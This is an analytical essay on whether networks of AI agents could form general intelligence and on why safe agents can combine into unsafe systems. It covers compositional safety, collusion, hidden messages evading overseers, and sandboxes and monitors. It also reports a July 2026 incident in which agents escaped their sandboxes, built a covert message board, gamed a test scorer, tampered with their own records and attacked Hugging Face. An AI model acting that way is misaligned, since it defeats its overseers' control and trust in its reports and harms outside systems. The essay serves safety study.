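Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services are an earlier version of the patchwork idea that relies less on interaction. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, separates competence from learning. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories, people would still recognise the scientist's intelligence. Similarly, a released AI system can be competent without changing as it works. Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A collection of services has this ability if its services include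 developing new ones. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI, without implying that the whole is an agent.

Drexler imagines all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of that space. A system could turn a request into an embedding and select the service with the nearest embedding. If no service covered the request, a slower service that needs more resources would train a new one. The services need not share a goal. Two can compete for the same job, or one can criticise another's plan, and a client can consult either separately.

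Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, called these ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but doubted many of the conclusions. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), he considered a "population AGI", a general intelligence made up of many AI systems. He pointed out that people have found it much easier to improve how they coordinate than how their brains work. In a comment on that post, Donald Hobson questioned whether there is a sharp boundary between one AI and many. He suggested imagining cutting every cable between two groups of computers. If both groups still pursue goals effectively, there were at least two AIs. The four financial agents would fare unequally in this test, because the orchestrator would still be a capable language model while the document reader would have no documents to read.

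*The gathering swarm*, Gharbawi's post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, is closer to the original proposal. It argues that general intelligence could arise from a group of narrow agents without top-down design. Gharbawi compares this to ant colonies, which coordinate through chemical trails, and to brains, in which no single neuron is intelligent. One of his AI examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, which learned partly by playing against many versions of itself. He concedes that his examples lack the agency and intentionality that general intelligence requires. They also lack breadth, since AlphaStar played only one game. Ants and neurons evolved to work together, unlike models from different companies.

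Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, has proposed a more demanding kind of cooperation called cognitive synergy. In his OpenCog design, separate processes for drawing logical inferences, learning procedures, recalling events and directing attention all work on the same store of knowledge, so that when one gets stuck, another can help. For example, a logical search with too many possible next steps could use memories of similar problems to choose among them. This requires the processes to see each other's partial results, whereas A2A lets agents hide their memory and reasoning. A network of private agents might therefore have all of these skills but little synergy. OpenCog has not become generally intelligent, so cognitive synergy has not yet been shown to produce general intelligence.

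### Replacing the language model with a table

Most working systems include a language model that is already broad. Connecting it to specialists may add some skills but very little generality.

A fixed routing table could replace the language model in such a system. Each row would list a type of request and the specialists that should handle it, in order. For example, "Analyse this company" might lead to a search, then extraction of figures, a standard calculation and a report template. The system could work well for requests that match a row. Hearsay-II relied on fixed conditions in a similar way.

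The table would fail on a request that its designer hadn't anticipated, such as whether a company's sudden interest in Arctic ports makes sense given its debts. It could not ask what the user meant or detect that a filing belonged to another company with the same name. With 20 specialists and chains of one to five steps, there are still about 3.4 million possible sequences, but the system needs a way to choose the right one for each request. The table contains only the choices its designer foresaw. If the designer adds a row that sends every unfamiliar request to a general language model, the system regains its breadth, but only because the language model is part of it again.

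One reply uses Drexler's tiles. Matching a request to the nearest embedding is more flexible than looking it up in a table, and the matcher can be fairly narrow. If the services cover enough of the space and new ones fill the gaps, the whole system could be general even though the matcher isn't. This would work best for requests that one service can handle. The question about Arctic ports requires several services in an order that depends on each one's results, so the system also needs a planner. That planner would have to be almost as broad as the language model it replaced.

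Another reply is that removing a part shows only whether the system needs it. A company might collapse without its managers, but that doesn't mean the managers could do all the work. The experiment therefore also needs a version that keeps the language model but removes the specialists. Suppose the full system solves 80 of 100 varied tasks. If the language model alone solves 70, including every task that the table version solves, only 10 depend on the combination. If the language model alone solves 30 and the table version solves 20, with 10 tasks solved by both, they cover 40 tasks between them and the other 40 depend on the combination. The second result would support premise 5 if the tasks that depend on the combination were spread over many kinds of ability.

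As language models improve, the first result becomes more likely. When Drexler published his report in 2019, he could fairly describe AI systems as narrow and generality as a challenge. A single language model can now translate, summarise, write code and plan, so it already does many of the tasks that he expected separate services to do.

### Recombining old skills and acquiring new ones

Parts with fixed parameters can combine their skills in new ways, but that may not be enough for general intelligence. A network without a service for transcribing a rare language can't create such a service just by passing messages. It could write notes on the language in its external store, which might help a language model, but a speech recogniser with fixed parameters would process the recordings exactly as before.

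In Drexler's view, the network could acquire the skill without changing any existing part. One service would collect recordings, another would train a speech recogniser, and the network would add the recogniser to its list. This is a good answer to the claim that frozen parts can never gain a skill. But it also changes the original proposal, because the network now needs recordings from outside, computation for training and a way to check the transcripts, none of which the closed loop has.

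It is hard to measure how far AI systems can already develop other AI systems. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. The figure somewhat supports Drexler's expectation that AI would help develop AI, but it is weak evidence that a collection of narrow services could do the same, because Claude is a family of general models.

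### Whether single models absorb the gains

Developers can turn a successful network into training material for a single model by recording how the orchestrator divided tasks and what the specialists replied, then training the model to do similar work. Johan Land's composed system lost its record on ARC-AGI-2 within a month. If this happens every time, networks may only achieve early what the next model will do alone. Hobson's comment on Ngo's post gives a reason to expect this, which is that many of the obstacles to modifying a human brain don't apply to AI. People had to improve their institutions because they couldn't retrain their brains, but AI developers can improve the model itself.

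Some advantages of a network are harder for a single model to acquire. A hospital's agent may have access to records that no outside company can legally use for training, and a laboratory's agent may control an instrument. Tomašev and colleagues also expect specialists to stay cheaper for particular jobs. Even when a single model catches up, it takes time, and the network may have gained another skill by then. A network could therefore be the first to become general without staying ahead for long. This is enough for Tomašev and colleagues' argument about where AGI might first appear, but it doesn't show that connecting systems produces a generality that no single system could have.

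### Wide skills without a common aim

A network can have every necessary skill and still fail at a long project. Suppose a clinic asks a market of agents to organise its move to a new building. One agent books the lorries, another transfers the patient records and a third informs the patients. Each might do its own job well while no agent makes sure the records arrive before the patients. Gharbawi calls this danger fragmentation, in which parts of a system develop incompatible goals.

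He replies that human societies have the same problem and often manage it through shared norms and institutions. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives the example of a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. One of the clinic's agents could similarly have the role of checking the order of the work. But people developed courts over centuries, and somebody would have to design or adapt the equivalent for agents, whereas the bold version of the proposal assumes that connecting the systems is enough.

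Drexler would say that general ability doesn't require a common aim. The client supplies the aim, and the services only have to meet it. Tomašev and colleagues similarly describe AGI, on their economic view, as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. This view fits definitions that rate what a system can do, but it makes the boundary of the system hard to draw. Together, the people and programs connected to the internet can do almost any intellectual task, but few would call the internet an AGI. A reasonable minimum is that a user can give the network one request and get one finished result without coordinating the work. A network can meet this standard without any goals of its own between requests.

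### Voices inside one model

Some researchers argue that single models already contain something like a group. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with related models that had not had the same training. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. The study used 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other areas, and used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for signs of conversation in the working. These signs were much more common in the reasoning models' working than in the other models' working of similar length on the same problem.

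| Sign of conversation | DeepSeek-R1, increase over related model | QwQ-32B, increase over related model |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a question and answers it | 35 points | 46 points |
| Shifts to another perspective | 21 points | 38 points |
| Reconciles conflicting views | 19 points | 34 points |

The judge also divided the working into voices with different personalities and expertise. In one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptical checker. To test the judge, the researchers gave it transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It assigned 82 percent of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 percent when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this test can't show how often the judge would find several voices in one person's reasoning.

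Reasoning is easy to redescribe as a conversation. *DialogueReason* (2025) follows Minsky in attributing the "Wait..." that often appears in a model's reasoning to a "reflection agent". By that standard, anyone who stops to correct a mistake contains at least two agents. If the society of agents inside a model is more than a description, changing their conversation should change the results.

Kim and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found an internal pattern that becomes active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversation. They then had the model play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent.

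The stronger pattern also made the model check its results about six more times per puzzle. In the researchers' statistical analysis, checking and similar habits accounted for about a fifth of the effect on accuracy. The rest is unexplained and need not be social. For example, a word of surprise may just prompt the model to try another calculation. Randomly chosen conversational patterns also helped, but only about 4 points more than randomly chosen patterns of other kinds.

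In another experiment, the researchers first trained small models on correct solutions to the same Countdown problems, written either as dialogues or as monologues. They then trained the models with rewards for right answers and the correct format. After 40 steps of this second stage, the dialogue version of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved about 38 percent of puzzles and the monologue version 28 percent. With a Llama model of similar size, the figures were 40 and 18 percent after 150 steps. A Qwen model trained only with rewards eventually caught up with the dialogue version, and it developed some conversational habits as it learned. Dialogue therefore seems to help small models learn, at least on this puzzle.

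Kim and colleagues leave open whether the working is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. Evans and colleagues, two of whom also took part in Kim's study, are less cautious and write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" reasoning models' greater accuracy on hard problems. The experiments that changed the conversation used much smaller models, mostly on a number game, so they can't establish the claim for DeepSeek-R1 or today's most capable models.

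The voices in a reasoning model all come from one set of parameters and share one text, so the model isn't a composed system. If it still gets the benefits of several perspectives, developers have less reason to connect separately built models. Evans and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that because reasoning is social, the way to increase ability is to build richer societies, with the hierarchy and division of labour that a single model's conversation lacks. The study didn't compare a reasoning model with a network of separate models, so it can't show which view is right.

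### How anyone could tell

Tomašev and colleagues propose that a network must meet two conditions to count as patchwork AGI: it routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone, and it does so over a wide enough range of abilities to count as general. This criterion would miss some networks that many people would call general. Suppose ten specialists each master one of the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues, and a perfect router sends each task to the right one. The network would get full marks on a test of those abilities, yet there might be no task on the test that one of the specialists couldn't solve alone, because connecting them had added only access to them.

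A more informative test would use unfamiliar tasks, chosen after the network was complete, that need several abilities at once. One task might be to learn the rules of a new board game from a video, explain them to a beginner and then play well against someone who changes one rule. The testers would have to stop people from filling gaps in the network's skills, and repeat some of the tasks a month later to see what it had retained. If the network succeeded across most of the ten abilities and its best agent didn't, that would be good evidence that the network had general ability. To show that the connections were responsible, the network would also have to win the equal-budget comparison.

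Perhaps nobody will run such a test at the right time. Developers usually test one agent or product, and Gharbawi argues that tests of individual agents will miss what the agents can do together. Testing every group isn't feasible. One hundred agents can form about 75 million different groups of five, so testing each group for one minute would take 143 years. The members of a group may also belong to different companies, each of which can see only its own agent's records. Agents also copy themselves, create helpers and disappear, so a network that passes a test may no longer exist a few days later.

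Goertzel has argued that a system that depends on cognitive synergy may perform poorly until nearly all its parts are in place, so small improvements could give little warning of general intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring the most difficult tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether some agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. The first two measure ability fairly directly, but frequent communication is weaker evidence, since two copies of Claude can exchange dozens of messages that contain little more than thanks.

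Monitoring also requires a boundary around the network. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes an agent economy that forms without planning and trades freely with people as, in practice, the existing human economy with AI agents taking part. A general ability that emerged there might first appear as a few firms completing unusually varied work with fewer employees, and their competitors could easily attribute this to better management or a new model.

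## Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

A network doesn't have to be generally intelligent to behave in ways its builders didn't expect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions two simple pricing programs on Amazon that kept adjusting to each other in 2011 until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. This can happen if one seller's program always charges 1 percent less than its rival, while the other seller has a better reputation and so uses a program that always charges 25 percent more. Each rule makes sense if the rival's price stays fixed. When the programs respond to each other, every round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, and a $100 book passes $24 million after 59 rounds. Anyone who knew both rules could predict this, but each seller normally knows only its own.

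### When safety is compositional

A property is compositional if the whole has it whenever every part has it. For example, if neither of two agents can send messages outside the company, and joining them only adds a channel between them, then the pair can't send messages outside either. But being unable to reveal private files to outsiders is not compositional.

Tiberio Caetano of Australia's Gradient Institute says on the website of the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources that "a collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." Suppose a company has two agents. The first can read customers' private files but can't send messages outside the company. The second answers customers' emails but can't open the files. Neither can leak a file on its own. The company then gives them a shared work log to help them cooperate. Someone pretending to be a customer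 emails the second agent about an order. The second agent posts the question in the log, the first replies with the customer's address and payment history, and the second emails that reply to the impostor. Both agents stayed within their permissions and tried to be helpful, but together they leaked private information.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal proof with the same structure. It represents a system as a set of capabilities, together with rules about which capabilities make others possible. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything that A makes possible once every applicable rule has been applied. In the example, the only rule is that reading and sending together make leaking possible:

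cl({read}) = {read}

cl({send}) = {send}

cl({read, send}) = {read, send, leak}

A set of capabilities is safe if its closure, meaning everything those capabilities make possible, contains nothing forbidden. The sets {read} and {send} are each safe but their union is not, which proves that combining safe sets can produce an unsafe one. This can happen only if some rule requires more than one capability. If every rule required just one, then anything the pair could reach, one of them could already reach alone.

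Spera concedes that the mathematics isn't new. Security engineers have known for decades that harmless permissions can combine into a harmful one. The proof adds a warning for companies that test agents one at a time and then connect them. Spera also examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools, and 42.6 percent included a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. Most such steps are innocent, like issuing an itinerary once both the flight and the hotel are booked. The figure therefore shows that the necessary kind of rule is common, but it doesn't measure how often such rules lead to something dangerous. Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and has a provisional patent on the methods, so he has an interest in the problem looking important.

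Two of Spera's conclusions need qualifying. In his model, every part of a safe system is also safe, so danger can come from joining systems but never from splitting them. This follows from an assumption that capabilities only make more things possible. Real systems also have parts that restrain others, such as a filter that removes private details from outgoing email, and a system that is safe with the filter may be unsafe without it. Spera also writes that better design of the components can't fix the problem. It could in the company's case, if the first agent never put private information into any channel, including the work log. That stricter property is compositional, so if every agent has it, the whole system does too. But it would also prevent the first agent from telling its partner where to send a parcel.

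If a designer knows all the rules, a program can quickly check whether a particular group of agents can reach something forbidden. Finding the smallest dangerous combinations is much harder, and no known method does it quickly in every case. The larger obstacle in practice is that nobody has the full list of rules. The company would have caught the leak only if someone had thought to include the rule that reading and sending together allow a leak.

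*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a dangerous computation divided into pieces. If one agent carries out all the pieces, its monitor can see them all and only has to work out what they do together. If two agents carry out half each, each agent's monitor sees only one half. A monitor that read both agents' messages would see the whole computation, but the agents may belong to different companies.

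Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) base their analysis for the Australian government, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, on this difference in who controls the agents. One organisation may govern every agent, several may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. The company with the leaky work log governs all its agents, so it could read the log. If the second agent belonged to an outside call centre, the company would need the call centre's agreement. On the open internet, it might not know whose agent had received the file.

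### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The leak happened because the agents had complementary permissions. Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents have different goals and reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should be competing.

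To test for miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A separate model described pictures of the road in words, and the two specialists chose what to do. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Two copies of GPT-3.5 without the special training failed twice.

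Each specialist would have done well among drivers trained like itself, so testing it in its own country would have revealed nothing wrong. The experiment used two rules that were bound to clash, so its failure rate is weak evidence of how often specialists will clash by accident. But the general-purpose copies coordinated better because they had the same habits, which is still a problem for the idea of composing specialists. A shared rule would prevent the clash, but only if someone noticed in time that one was missing.

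As an example of conflict, Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues. Groups of language-model agents faced a social dilemma over a shared resource, in which they fished a lake, grazed animals on common land or ran polluting factories. The best of 15 models preserved the resource in only 54 percent of runs. When one agent began to take too much, others often responded by taking more. Those models are now old, but in the social dilemmas of Willis and colleagues, where the strategies came from 2026 models, the larger groups also lost most of the possible gains.

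The evidence on collusion comes from real markets. In 2017 German petrol stations began to adopt programs that set prices using past sales, the weather and competitors' prices. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 9 percent at stations with any competitors, and by 28 percent where there were just two stations. Higher margins alone could mean only that the programs estimated demand more accurately, but the larger effect with two stations points to collusion, because two sellers can learn to avoid a price war more easily than ten can. This could happen without the programs exchanging messages or anyone intending it, since each program only had to learn that cutting its price was unprofitable.

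Collusion is harder to detect when agents can talk. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, experimenters told one language model to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that a second model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice it. GPT-4 succeeded 26 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 percent, although neither had been trained to do this. The models did better when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. The models were following instructions, so the results are evidence of ability but not of any tendency to conspire.

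Hammond and colleagues then list seven conditions that make these failures more likely.

| Risk factor | How it can cause a failure |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another needs, and can't or won't share it |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent spreads through its connections |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours agents with harmful habits |
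| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to each other create a feedback loop, as the pricing programs did |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, so they miss agreements that would benefit them all |
| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into a system with new abilities or goals |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit the connections between agents, or use many agents at once |

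The categories overlap. The leak through the work log is a case of emergent agency, because the pair can do something that neither agent can do alone, and also a security failure, because an impostor exploited it. Only emergent agency resembles what supporters of composed systems hope for, though the new ability may be as narrow as leaking a file. Under security, Hammond and colleagues also warn that people can combine models for misuse that each model's own safeguards would have prevented if it were used alone.

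### How much evidence there was by early 2026

Most of these examples come from simulations or simple pricing software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the wider evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts. It warns that errors can spread and grow as agents pass work to one another, which also happened in the team experiments of Kim and colleagues. It adds that agents built on the same model or using the same tools may all fail at once, so a copy of an agent is a poor checker of that agent's work.

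Bengio and colleagues say that evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited". Their table of examples includes only one documented multi-agent failure, the mismanagement of shared resources. They also point out that it is hard to decide who is liable when a failure is difficult to trace through several agents.

Existing theory doesn't explain when a group of agents is more reliable than its members and when it is less reliable, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists this as an open question. Classical results on majority voting assume independent errors, and they don't cover pipelines, debates or agents that delegate work to others.

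The February 2026 International AI Safety Report described AI systems as showing early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control. They showed these signs only in laboratory settings, where they usually failed in basic ways or were caught. Five months later, a large group of agents got much further.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, which runs an online library of AI models. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and all the models were running with reduced safeguards.

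OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to examine what the agents had done. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings for 7 to 13 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents were each working in a separate sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from one another and from the outside world. They found a way to communicate and set up an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that worked on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days cooperating on ways to make the scoring program accept the cheated answers, including attempts to tamper with the records of their own work.

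Over the week the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, nearly 60 for each agent, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, readers picked out passages from the full report that show how the group worked. Some agents recruited others that had almost used up their computing budget, or that believed they had spoiled their own attempt by seeing an answer, by arguing that their remaining effort could help hundreds of others. One agent got approval from the board, then used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description. Another took part in the break-in but rejected a plan to trick people into giving access. At least one refused to join the attack, describing it in its reasoning as malicious activity to avoid.

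In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data. A month later, METR concluded that the agents already had the answers and mainly wanted to find out how the ExploitGym scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents' instructions implied that an answer obtained by an unintended route would not count, so they needed to know what the scorer could detect. The report estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the programs in the test could not be broken into in the intended way, which left many agents with no honest way to succeed.

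"Motive" here means the reasons the agents wrote down for their actions. METR found that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to avoid detection by people, and that their tampering was aimed mostly at the scorer. METR inferred this from text, some of which was unreliable, since 7 percent of the transcripts it examined had been faked.

The investigation had other limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI restricted it to one week. METR and Redwood spent six days on site and could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. They had far too much text for a few people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. In one case, an AI reviewer failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first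 had been too harsh, because the board had approved the action. The account of why the agents acted as they did depends a good deal on such judgements, though the main numbers depend little on them.

### What came from the group

OpenAI had reason to expect the agents' behaviour. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the behaviour had appeared in its research environment more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The attack was therefore less emergent than it first seemed, in the loosest sense of "emergent", which is that the builders didn't expect it.

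The willingness to cheat probably didn't come from the group either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has had similar cases of agents leaving their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has recorded dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. A single agent that couldn't complete its task honestly might well have tried to leave its sandbox and fool the scorer.

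What a single agent could not have done is use the findings of 1,199 others. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a break-in needs three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 0.2 percent chance of making each one before its budget runs out. If the agents are truly isolated, one of them has to make all three. The chance that any of the 1,200 does so is about 1 in 100,000. If they share a message board, it is enough for each discovery to be made by somebody. The chance of that is

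1 − 0.998¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 91%

for each discovery, and 0.91³, or about 75 percent, for all three. The individual agents are no more skilful in the second case than in the first.

One agent with 1,200 times the budget and a good set of notes would also have a 75 percent chance in this example. The gain comes from accumulating results, which doesn't require a group, so the incident isn't evidence that many agents do better than one on the same total budget. It matters for safety because OpenAI gave each agent a fixed amount of computation, and this limit on each agent doesn't limit the group in the same way. The limit is not compositional, because 1,200 agents that share their results have 1,200 budgets to use on the same problem.

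Recruitment and approval through the board also required a group. An agent that had nearly used up its budget had little reason to continue until others told it that its work could help them. The agent with the malicious change had the support of its peers, and an AI reviewer later treated that support as an excuse. Nobody designed these practices, and no orchestrator assigned the work. They are better evidence of spontaneous organisation than the agreed letters in the naming game, because the agents were working on a long and difficult job. How much difference the practices made is unknown. Finding out would require giving the same agents the same tasks with and without the board, and METR could not run the main model even once.

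The incident only partly fits the pattern of safe parts forming an unsafe whole. The agents were capable hackers with reduced safeguards, so OpenAI could not have called them safe individually and relied on keeping them apart. Unlike the two office agents, whose company chose to install their shared log, OpenAI's agents made their own channel out of systems meant to isolate them. To know what a set of agents can do together, a designer therefore also has to know which of them can communicate, and OpenAI was wrong about that for days.

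### What the incident leaves open about general intelligence

Some features of the incident support the bold version of the proposal. The agents worked for days without a person directing them, built up shared knowledge and divided the work. However, the test gave them a definite goal, and whenever they tried something on a real computer system, they could see from the result whether it had worked. The closed loop of premise 3 has no such outside feedback.

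The agents also aren't an example of specialists becoming general by combining. Most ran on the same general-purpose model, which was already good at hacking, and nearly all had started with the same kind of task. Cooperating took them further in hacking. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the board would have helped them write a history of a frozen harbour or learn an unfamiliar game, and the agents had no reason to try.

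## Proposed safeguards, and the case that modular systems are safer

Some researchers want developers to build AI from connected specialists because they think this would be safer than one very capable general model. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should choose an agent's limits deliberately instead of always trying to remove them. Other researchers expect networks of agents to grow anyway and propose rules to contain them. Both groups have to deal with the fact that systems that are safe individually can be unsafe when combined.

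### Specialists with deliberate limits

Hyland and colleagues call an agent bounded if limits on its information, design, resources or permitted actions keep it from fully achieving some set of goals. A calculator does the sums it supports as well as anything could, but it can't prove a theorem. Two agents can have different limits on the same task. A chess program that looks up stored positions plays better with more memory but not with more thinking time, while a chess engine that searches ahead plays much better with more time. A designer who wants to restrict what an agent can do therefore has to know which limits affect its performance.

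A bounded multi-agent system joins specialised agents for a task. The paper's example has a planner, a reasoner, a coder, an information retriever, a monitor and a verifier. Each is good at its own job and weak at most other things, including manipulating people and pursuing hidden goals. By contrast, a large general model tends to gain useful and dangerous abilities together, and developers find it hard to remove the dangerous ones without damaging the rest.

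Suppose a hospital uses three agents to order medicines. One forecasts demand from patient records, one compares prices on suppliers' websites, and one fills in orders up to a fixed amount. If hidden instructions on a website take over the price agent, it can report false prices, but it has no patient records to steal and can't place an order. A single agent with all three sets of permissions could do much more damage. Hyland and colleagues warn in particular against giving one agent private data, untrusted web content and unrestricted outside communication, a combination that security researchers call the "lethal trifecta".

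Narrow agents should also be easier to test, because a tester can list what each may receive, produce and access. Hyland and colleagues accept that the system will have less general ability for the same amount of computation. Their case rests mostly on earlier studies and on comparisons with organisms, companies and markets, so it is more a research proposal than a demonstrated result. They also note that designers have no theory for working out which limits would produce a chosen set of strengths and weaknesses. The proposal needs methods that remove selected abilities, but methods for shrinking models, such as training a small model to imitate a large one, are usually designed to preserve abilities.

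### What keeps the whole bounded

No part of the system must have enough ability, information and authority to control the others. The orchestrator is the most likely to break this condition. If it has access to all the information and every tool, the designers have rebuilt the general model they wanted to avoid. Hyland and colleagues suggest giving orchestrators narrow instructions for assigning work, having several check one another, and referring critical decisions to people. But a very narrow orchestrator would fail on unfamiliar requests, as a fixed routing table does. They accept that some work, such as open-ended research, needs more general agents or people. A bounded system therefore either lacks some of the breadth that premise 5 requires or relies on a supervised general agent to provide it.

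The agents also have to communicate only through channels that people can read and monitor. This rules out most trained bridges, because people can't read the vectors they carry. Text is better, although language models can hide messages in it. Agents may also create their own channels, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 incident.

Even if these conditions hold, limits on each agent don't guarantee a limit on the group, as the two office agents showed when they leaked a customer's file. Hyland and colleagues would separate the steps that a harmful act requires. The agent that proposes an action shouldn't be the one that approves it, and the agent that can read private data shouldn't be the one that can send messages. Checks between the agents then have to stop harmful combinations. Suppose an approving agent rejects 95 percent of harmful proposals, and the proposing agent can keep submitting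 new versions. If each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of 14 versions gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

The system therefore also needs a limit on attempts that covers the whole group, because agents could get around individual limits by dividing the attempts among themselves.

Hyland and colleagues expect bounded agents to accomplish together what none can do alone, which makes the system useful. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same effect and worry that it could produce patchwork AGI. Hyland and colleagues concede that a group may be harder to predict than a single model, but argue that people can inspect its messages and logs more easily than a large model's internal activity. That argument is reasonable for a system whose owner controls all the channels, but much weaker for agents from many companies on the open internet.

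### Four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for this harder case, a market in which agents buy and sell one another's skills. The layers are market design, baseline safety for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. They don't expect any one measure to be enough. If each layer stops 80 percent of harmful actions and the layers fail independently, 0.16 percent (0.2⁴) get past all four. If all the layers miss the same actions, 20 percent get through. Independence is hard to achieve when agents, monitors and AI judges all use the same model.

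Insulation is the central measure in market design. The market would run in a sandbox, apart from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved connections, and people would check their outputs before they affected anything real. Tomašev and colleagues admit that insulation conflicts with usefulness, because a market that can't affect the world has little economic value, but every connection to the world is a possible way out of the sandbox. They call this the "leakage problem".

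They also doubt that human approval would be enough, because a capable group might manipulate its reviewers or work too fast for them. In one week of July 2026, OpenAI's agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 29 working weeks to review them all. Developers already put individual agents in sandboxes, but the July agents escaped from theirs. For whole markets, Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small, well-defined cases.

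A market could also require an agent to pay a deposit before taking on a risky job. The agent would lose the deposit if an overseer found that it had acted maliciously or carelessly. If a harmful act earns $10,000, which the owner keeps even if the act is caught, and overseers catch one such act in five, the deposit has to exceed $50,000 for the act to lose money on average. A deposit deters harm only if the agent or its owner responds to financial loss. It might not have deterred OpenAI's agents, which were mainly trying to find out how a scoring program worked.

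In the baseline layer, every agent would have to be interruptible, meaning an authorised overseer could stop it safely. Stopping one program is routine, but an agent may have delegated parts of its work. If it delegates to three agents, each of those delegates to three more, and each of those nine does the same, 40 agents are involved. An overseer who stops only the first leaves 39 running. If the market's records miss one delegation in ten, each missing entry hides everything further down that branch, so on average about nine of the 40 agents continue. Interruptibility therefore depends on nearly complete records, which are much harder to get once work crosses company boundaries.

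Work on another baseline measure, limiting the harm when someone tricks a language model with malicious instructions, is further along. Tomašev and colleagues cite CaMeL, a system researchers built in 2025 that uses a separate program to control where information may go. The program enforces its rules even if the model has accepted the malicious instructions. In the office example, such a program could block an email containing a customer's address unless the recipient was that customer. This would work only if somebody had written that rule and both agents' data passed through the program.

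Tomašev and colleagues model the regulatory layer on company law. A company can be liable as a single legal entity, so an injured customer doesn't have to identify the employee who made the mistake. To apply this to agents, a court would need to know which agents acted together and who has to pay. They therefore propose that every agent, including those created by other agents, have an identity that nobody can forge, tied to a verified legal owner. Insurers could add pressure by charging more for riskier agents or refusing to cover them.

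Company liability is well established, but its extension to groups of agents is not. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), no major jurisdiction had passed a law specifically on liability for autonomous agents by mid-2026, and courts and lawyers were adapting existing rules with inconsistent results. The guide is a weak legal source, since it gives the wrong fines for the EU's AI Act. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge more generally that many of their measures still need practical development.

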